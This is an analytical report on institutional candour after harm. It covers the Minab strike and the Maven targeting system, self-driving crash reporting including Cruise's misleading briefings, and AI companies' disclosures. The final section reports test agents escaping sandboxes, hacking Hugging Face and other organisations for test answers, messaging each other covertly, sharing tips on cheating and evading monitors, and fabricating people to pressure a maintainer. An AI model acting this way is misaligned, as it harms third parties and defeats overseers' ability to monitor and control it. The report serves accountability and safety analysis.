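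Central Command, which had carried out the strike, designated an investigator from outside its ranks but kept control of the report. The investigator submitted a first version in April, but Central Command held on to it, according to Egypt Independent (2026). In May its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the work was nearly finished. He also promised an unclassified version, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. In July CNN reported that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, and quoted an official who said that Central Command had "locked down the investigation".

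Congress has pushed for disclosure with little success. In a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators asked for the complete investigation and a public version by 20 July. A Senate defence bill would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until lawmakers receive unredacted civilian harm investigations, according to WOKV. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

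In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold back the investigation until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still had not released it by 26 November. Trump came closest to an acknowledgement in June, when he said, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty." But *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (Sky News, 2026) reports that he also said that month, "I don't think it was us."

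### What part AI played

Accounts differ on how much Maven, the military's AI targeting system, contributed to the strike. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was a common kind of human mistake (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake.

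According to Albergotti, the base was a "deliberate" target, meaning planners selected it in advance, and it probably came from a list the military built up over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would also have reviewed the target in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, though a simple internet search might have been enough. It is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison.

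Bloomberg's later account, as Erfan relays it, gives AI a larger role. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped staff complete checks in minutes that used to take hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site either. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. After the strike, though, it added a feature to Maven that re-reviews intelligence and flags inconsistencies.

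The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People let the record go out of date years before the war, so a slower campaign could also have hit the school. But if staff skipped a check because they thought Maven was doing it, their reliance on Maven was a contributing cause, even though the software never misread a photograph. Palantir's new feature is some evidence that such a check was feasible. Probably only the unpublished investigation will show what each person believed about Maven that morning.

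In most cases nobody will be able to establish whether an AI-assisted strike killed a civilian, because the records don't exist. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Independent*, examines the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student who was standing a few metres from a parked car when a US strike hit it on the night of 2–3 February 2024. US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said the same month that machine-learning algorithms had helped to identify the targets.

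According to local reports, the strike killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon eventually admitted one death, and Airwars identified the victim as al-Rawi. A condolence letter to his brother, dated January 2025, contained nothing about how he died, and the family says it received no payment from the US military. When Airwars asked about AI, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

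If the second statement is true, the first means little, because an inquiry will find no indication of something that nobody recorded. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, says none has yet examined the technology used to choose the target. The military could acknowledge al-Rawi's death without learning whether its software contributed to it.

Keeping such a record would not be especially hard. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Project Maven, already attaches a standard label to AI-generated intelligence products. If those labels were kept in the file for each strike, an assessor could at least compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of operations that use AI cannot say whether its tools make things better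 or worse.

### Britain, the Netherlands and Israel

Other armed forces also investigate themselves. Britain says that its air campaign against Islamic State killed or injured more than 4,000 fighters and killed one civilian, in a drone strike in Syria in 2018. No other modern air campaign on that scale has come close to such a ratio, and some of the British strikes hit the crowded city of Mosul. Britain's demand for firm proof of a civilian death probably kept other deaths out of the count.

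In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, setting off explosives that destroyed much of the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians. The defence minister told parliament soon afterwards that she knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch strikes. The government acknowledged responsibility only in November 2019, after Dutch journalists had identified the aircraft as Dutch. It paid for community projects rather than compensating individual families. An independent commission led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025 that the Dutch had relied too heavily on American intelligence and had kept parliament poorly informed. No comparable outside commission has examined an American strike from these wars.

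Israel's response to one of its own strikes in Gaza shows that a military can publish a cause and discipline officers within a week, even during a war, when it wants to. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen, killing seven aid workers. The prime minister acknowledged the strike the next day. Within four days the army had published findings that its officers had misidentified the passengers and broken its own procedures, and had dismissed two officers and reprimanded others. The charity still wanted an independent inquiry because it did not think the army could credibly investigate itself. Six of the dead were foreigners, whose governments demanded answers, and Palestinian families have rarely had an answer so fast.

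### Secrecy and outside reports

Armed forces have real reasons to say little. A full account of how they chose a target could reveal intelligence sources to an enemy, and Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Central Command told The Intercept that it would be inappropriate to comment on Minab during the investigation, because early statements can turn out wrong or influence witnesses.

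The military also has some reason to doubt outside reports. Monitoring groups cannot see strike logs or classified video, and a government or armed group that controls an area can inflate the numbers or pressure witnesses. In Minab, the first official Iranian toll of at least 175 was about 12% above the prosecutor's final count, which is a good reason to be careful with early figures. But Iran was right in its main claim, that an American missile had hit a school full of children, while the American president's claim was wrong.

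Outsiders often have evidence that the military lacks, as the reporters in Kabul did. According to Just Security, a RAND Corporation study commissioned by the Pentagon found that the Pentagon relied on incomplete data in its assessments and investigations. Remote interviews with survivors would fill some of the gaps without sending anyone to the site.

The need to protect intelligence also does not explain why Congress has not received the Minab report, since many of its members can read classified material. The Pentagon could publish a redacted version for everyone else. After aircraft accidents, it already runs a confidential safety inquiry and a separate one that it can release. Silence during an investigation is neutral only if everyone keeps to it, and on Minab the military declined to comment while the president blamed Iran.

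Secrecy is easier to justify when it protects the victims. Just Security advises the Pentagon not to announce apologies or payments until it has confirmed with survivors that doing so will not endanger them. A family in Minab that publicly accepted American money might well be at risk from its own government. The Pentagon could still acknowledge the strike publicly and make any payment privately.

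## Candour towards regulators after self-driving car crashes

American self-driving car companies have less freedom than armed forces to decide what to admit, because federal rules require them to report many crashes within days. But a company can still mislead the regulator with a report that is on time, fills in every box and contains nothing false. Candour also means volunteering facts that the regulator doesn't know to ask about. Cruise's first written report on its San Francisco crash met the one-day deadline but didn't mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

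### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA first issued its crash-reporting rules in June 2021. The current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It applies only to the companies it names, which include carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of driving software. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

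The order distinguishes between two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* does all the driving, at least in some conditions. *Level 2 driver assistance*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. For both, the order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A crash therefore still counts if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

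| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
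| Less damage, but the automated vehicle was the only one involved or hit something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash. A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, and the company can't wait until it has verified the claim. A crash can count even if the automated car touched nothing, for example if it allegedly made another vehicle crash by braking suddenly. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

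Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to update their reports on fixed dates. The 2025 amendment allowed five days and required updates only when a company receives materially new information. It also added the $1,000 threshold, stopped most duplicate reports of the same crash, and no longer required companies to report Level 2 crashes when the only trigger was a tow-away.

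A company can still tell NHTSA sooner. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that Waymo told the agency on the day of the crash and filed its written report on the fifth day, when NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo's early notice gave NHTSA five extra days to consider whether a fault might affect every car in the fleet.

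In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of reporting under the unchanged order. It had turned down requests to add near misses, mileage and independent checks of companies' reports, mostly because of the extra work. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen these arguments.

### Withheld crash narratives

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but a company can ask it to keep three details confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the free-text narrative of the crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency withholds these details until its chief counsel rules on a properly filed request.

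The narrative is the most useful of the three. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, quotes one about a robotaxi that had stopped at the kerb, where its passenger opened a door into the path of a passing SUV. The other fields on the form would show that two vehicles had collided, but not that a passenger's door was the reason. The remedy might be to warn passengers or choose a better stopping place, but a reader who thought the robotaxi had drifted out of its lane would not think of either.

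In the files NHTSA released in 2025, Waymo's reports generally included narratives of the crashes. Tesla had its narratives blacked out, including those for its new robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, so the public could learn that a Tesla had hit a fixed object and whether anyone was hurt, but not why it happened. Tesla has argued in court that rivals could use its crash data to judge each version of its technology. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Tesla's argument is hard to accept because Waymo has at least as much to lose to rivals and still publishes its narratives.

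A company can withhold a crash narrative from the public without being less candid towards NHTSA, which receives the full text. But withholding it does affect other regulators. NHTSA says federal law bars it from sharing confidential narratives with state governments, so a state official who wants to know why a Tesla crashed has to ask Tesla.

### Misleading counts and missing crashes

Self-driving companies complain that raw crash counts make them look dangerous. They have a point, because the order does not collect mileage. An operator with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has a fifth the crash rate of one with 20 crashes in 2 million miles, but looks five times worse in the published data.

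The counts also don't show who was at fault. Espeland, who works at NHTSA, presented an analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. The automated vehicle was the one struck in 94% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, and in 95% of crashes that involved a reversing vehicle. A car that gets hit can still be at fault, though. Many of the driverless cars in the sideswipes had stopped, and the car's software usually chooses where to stop.

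Consumer groups worry that many crashes are never reported. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) accuses many companies of having "drastically underreported crashes". Consumer Reports' later comments to NHTSA give two examples involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the programme to send crash data.

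Ford could not report crashes it did not know about, and the order does not require companies to look for them. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies that can monitor their cars to use that ability to find crashes. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The main flaw in crash counts depends on the type of vehicle. A robotaxi operator usually controls its whole fleet and receives data almost at once, so its count is probably close to complete but means little without mileage. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and their manufacturers may never hear about a crash, so those counts are too low by an unknown amount. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes simply because it detects more. Ranking companies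 by these counts therefore penalises those that make the most effort to detect crashes.

NHTSA responds that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, and that it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This is reasonable for finding defects, but people will keep comparing the published counts. Adding mileage for robotaxis would make the comparison much fairer and would take little work for companies that already track every mile.

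### What Cruise told its regulators

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise robotaxi braked, hit the woman whom a human-driven Nissan had thrown into its path, and stopped. According to Cruise, its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it set off again at about 7 mph with the woman underneath. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car stopped after about 20 feet, when it detected interference with a tyre, but it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

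After a crash that left a woman trapped beneath one of its self-driving cars, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents for its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director posted that the car had probably moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise briefed any regulator.

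Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with press coverage. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and executives felt "under siege". Staff showed reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact. They also told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and kept saying so for hours after senior communications staff knew it was wrong.

The plan for government officials was to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions. Employees called this letting "the video speak for itself". The results on 3 October varied widely, depending on the internet connection and what the officials asked.

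| Who Cruise briefed | What they saw on 3 October | Did Cruise mention the dragging? | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out | No | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | No | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Nothing; Cruise says it offered the video, and the commission's analyst says it didn't | No | 19 October |
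| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | Yes, when they asked | Watched it at the meeting |

Before the NHTSA briefing, a company lawyer had described the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes, but nobody raised it with the regulators. The discussion may even have misled them, because Cruise's presenter either said, or agreed with an official who said, that a car should never move while someone is trapped under it. He was probably talking about the rescue, but an official who had not seen the end of the video could easily have concluded that the car never moved.

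The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at that meeting said they had shown the full version, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. One interviewee had heard that a colleague came out of the meeting saying "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, but that connection problems had probably hidden the ending. It also thought the dispute over the video was irrelevant, since Cruise had not told the DMV in words about the dragging.

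Cruise left the written reports to a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging. He sent the first draft for approval to two company lawyers who did know, and neither added it. His second report, filed on 10 October, stated that there were no updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after pressure from its parent company, General Motors.

The old order required Cruise to file those later reports on fixed dates, which gave someone a reason to reread what it had written. The 2025 amendment removed that requirement. A company must still correct an error it discovers, but Cruise's lawyers already knew the missing fact, so no new information would have triggered an update.

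Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. Some of Cruise's behaviour supports these findings. The company confirmed the dragging when city officials asked, and NHTSA recorded that Cruise had sent it the video before filing the first written report. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. Ten months after the findings, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Whatever Cruise intended, its briefings were not candid. Regulators needed to know that the car had dragged someone, and Cruise relied on them to notice this in the video instead of telling them.

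The DMV imposed the first and most severe penalty on 24 October 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of how the car had behaved and partly because Cruise had not disclosed it. Cruise then paused driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Fortune (2024) reported. It offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle and eventually paid $112,500. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million and required a corrective action plan, regular reports and quarterly meetings, according to Insurance Journal (2024). With the $500,000 criminal fine, the total was about $2.1 million. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million.

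The fines were trivial for a company owned by General Motors, but losing the permits immediately stopped its driverless business in California. Nine employees left over the response to the crash, and the chief executive, the chief product officer and the head of communications also left. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition. For a company deciding what to tell regulators, losing its permit is probably a bigger threat than any fine.

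### Two federal agencies and Waymo's school buses

NHTSA can demand records, fine companies and press them to recall defective vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has no enforcement powers (Education Week, 2026). It looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, much as it does after a plane crash. Both agencies investigated Waymo after its robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

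On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed for a school bus, then passed it while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's own monitoring detected this, but the car had not hit anything, so the reporting order did not apply. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a similar incident in Georgia.

Waymo traced the behaviour to an August software release that changed how its cars predicted what other vehicles would do. After correctly stopping for a bus, a car could wrongly treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) identifies the faulty release, explains the error and gives the date of the first known case, which no police officer had noticed. It also discloses 12 traffic citations and reports no collisions.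 Cruise's first report was far less detailed.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Local station Talk1370 reports further violations in December, after the recall.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes one of the later cases, which had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was loading children. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the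 car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The car correctly stopped and treated the situation as uncertain, so correcting the fault described in the recall would not have prevented this incident. An investigator would need to ask what the assistant could see, how long they had to respond, and why the car acted on a single wrong answer. The NTSB is well placed to ask because it is not limited to defects that a recall could fix. It also made the Austin school district a party to the inquiry alongside Waymo, and the district's buses carry their own cameras, so investigators don't have to rely on the company for all their evidence.

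The NTSB's disadvantage is that it works more slowly than NHTSA, which had a recall less than two months after it opened its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board has added another Austin incident, from 25 March 2026, to its inquiry.

Waymo can fairly point out that it is not the main offender. Austin's school district recorded thousands of illegal passes of school buses in the 2025–26 school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers were responsible for the vast majority. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. Judging Waymo's claim to be safer would require knowing how often its cars met a stopped school bus, and neither the citations nor the recall report includes that figure.

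### Britain's inspectors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes candour a legal duty and keeps it separate from the investigation of accidents. Each company responsible for a self-driving vehicle must name a senior person to answer for the information it gives the regulator. The company commits a crime if it withholds required safety information or provides false or misleading information, and the named person can be personally liable. The offence is more serious if the kind of risk it concealed kills or seriously injures someone. A similar law would have given Cruise's lawyers a strong personal reason to read the paralegal's draft more carefully.

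The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to reduce future risk, not to establish blame or liability. Unlike NHTSA, they do not need to suspect a defect before investigating, and they have legal powers to obtain evidence rather than relying on what a company volunteers.

The transport secretary appoints these inspectors and also authorises the vehicles they investigate. That gives them less formal independence than the NTSB, which is separate from the US Department of Transportation. This may matter little in practice, because Britain's air accident investigators also work inside the transport department and have a good reputation for independence. The government planned to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have not yet had to criticise a vehicle that their minister authorised.

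## Public disclosure by AI companies

When an AI company finds that its model has harmed someone, it can usually choose what to publish, when and in what form. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both faced that choice after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Companies disclose such things in four main ways:

- a *notice to victims*, which is a private message to the people or organisations affected;
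- an *incident post*, usually a blog post with the company's first explanation;
- a *technical report*, which follows weeks later with a timeline and an account of the causes;
- a *system card*, the document that a company publishes with a new model to describe how it behaved in testing.

A private notice lets a victim change its passwords, but other AI companies don't see it and can't learn from it. System cards are public, but companies publish them when they release a model, and readers can miss an incident among the test results. Anthropic's cards, for example, had described one model that went looking for users' credentials, which would have given a careful reader some warning of the more serious incidents that came later.

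### Reports before 2026

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model overly flattering. Users noticed and complained almost at once, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

OpenAI acknowledged in the longer post that it had released the update even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, and the company had no specific test for flattery. It later called the release "the wrong call". OpenAI thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened an existing signal that limited flattery. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results were good. It did not estimate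 how many people the model had misled.

xAI's statement about Grok's "white genocide" replies, two weeks later, was much thinner. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, did not name whoever had made it, and promised to publish Grok's prompts in future.

Neither company could have hidden its problem, because anyone using the product could see it. But when agents misbehave inside a company's own testing systems, the company may be the only one that knows.

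### Eleven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack dates the first sign to 20 April 2026, when agents wrote a file to an internal service meant only for installing software. By 12 May they were leaving one another messages there. On 26 May agents reached the internet from training runs that OpenAI had meant to seal off. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time, but the report does not say whom the team told.

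On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

By then the agents had administrator-level control of the service. On 4 July they used it so heavily that it stopped working, and the next day responders found evidence of the takeover. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and reported a flaw in the software to the outside company that makes it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although the staff who handled the June alert had found the board ten days before the restart. The analyst's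 note about the Minab school was lost in a similar way.

The agents were back on the internet within about a day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

### From the victim's announcement to OpenAI's report

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it told users that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company did not know which model was responsible. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It also apologised for the disruption.

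OpenAI's report says the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security monitors raised another alert. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and in that time the agents read hundreds of OpenAI's stored secrets. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

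OpenAI made this public on 21 July, one day after telling Hugging Face. In its post, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal test answers while running with reduced safeguards, and called the incident unprecedented. The headline, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", was much less direct. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the activity on its own network, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack unaided. OpenAI left out the warnings in May and June and the takeover that responders had found on 5 July.

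OpenAI called these findings preliminary. A week later, on 28 July, it disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. It was still notifying the services' owners. It also said that the main model, which it had first described as "pre-release", was a research prototype never intended for release. Fortune (2026) compared this seven-bullet-point update with the 23-page report that Hugging Face published alongside it. Fortune also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided questions about the attack at a press event a few days earlier because the company was still investigating.

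OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, alongside a separate review by METR and Redwood Research. It also published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but admitted a fault only in the summary, where it wrote that they "should have".

OpenAI also admitted that it had not used its monitoring software on these tests. The software checks models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI was already using it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

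The report does not explain why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue on 27 June, and it refers to one of the other affected companies only as "Organization 1". It also describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to reconcile with eleven weeks of warnings.

OpenAI's corrective steps interrupted its model development. It stopped using the research model on 25 July and paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, on its newest models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring during any training or testing that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

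A smaller change, which responds more directly to the mistake of 27 June, requires responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the test carried on because nobody saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders would have to justify continuing, provided that OpenAI's system rated a similar alert as severe enough.

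### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. It found signs of trouble that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

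On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

In the tests, each model had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

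- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

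The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The company admitted that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It also argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It contrasted itself with OpenAI, partly on the grounds that it had found the incidents through a "proactive review". This description is generous because another company's admission prompted the search, although no victim had complained.

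Six weeks later Anthropic took back much of its explanation. In July it had accepted the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have based such strong claims about what Claude believed on that reasoning. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, adding clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

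Anthropic had also cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for "cautious optimism". In most of the reruns, that model continued, and Anthropic now thought it may have stopped by luck. The September assessment also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records. The July post had mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database, but no deletions.

Companies rarely revise a published account to make themselves look worse, and Anthropic deserves some credit for doing so. It also had a practical reason, because METR was about to examine the same transcripts.

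In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a fourth incident in a batch that the first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system and read one person's private information. Infosecurity Magazine reports that before the break-in, the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried repeatedly to give up, but a fault in the test software kept it running. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* notes that Anthropic found this case less worrying than the others, largely because the model had tried to stop.

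Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July, and found no other incident as serious. It notified all the affected parties. It published one full transcript but did not name the victims.

Anthropic described its main corrective steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It admitted that its monitoring had missed tests, "third-party evaluations above all", because it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now runs software that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed and the task solvable, and to tell the model explicitly what is off limits. In September it said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour,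 with criteria for what to report and when.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident during the same weeks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

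AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

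Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, where most of this took place, and contacted other affected parties. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and admitted that it had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to catch this behaviour while a test was running. It promised to add such monitoring, justify internet access case by case, and review its past tests for anything similar.

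Meta also disclosed that its systems had taken unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, according to KQ2 (2026).

### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

OpenAI's agents had also been active on DSEwiki, a dormant German site about programming. According to Willison, they began posting there on 24 May, and a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. In mid-June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst of activity at the start of July.

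The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published its findings on 4 September. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents had swapped tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The researchers also found that visitors linked to OpenAI had come to the wiki shortly before the activity stopped. They concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found out and shut the agents down.

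OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company did not say when it had learned of the episode. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not address the allegation about executives.

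OpenAI argued that the wiki incident resembled behaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. It promised a disclosure framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already had a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, but the wiki incident may not have been serious enough to qualify.

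The absence of a standard is a fair defence for not issuing a press release about a dormant wiki, but a poor one for not answering a direct question. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The representatives would have needed a list of known cases to judge how unusual the attack was, so OpenAI's response to them was not candid, however much it published elsewhere.

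By 9 September, outside researchers had found traces of agents on at least 12 more sites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). These sites included a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. On a public FBI site for crime statistics, agents had used other people's access keys to get past limits on automated requests. The researchers thought these agents were separate from the ones that had attacked Hugging Face.

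### Officials ask for more

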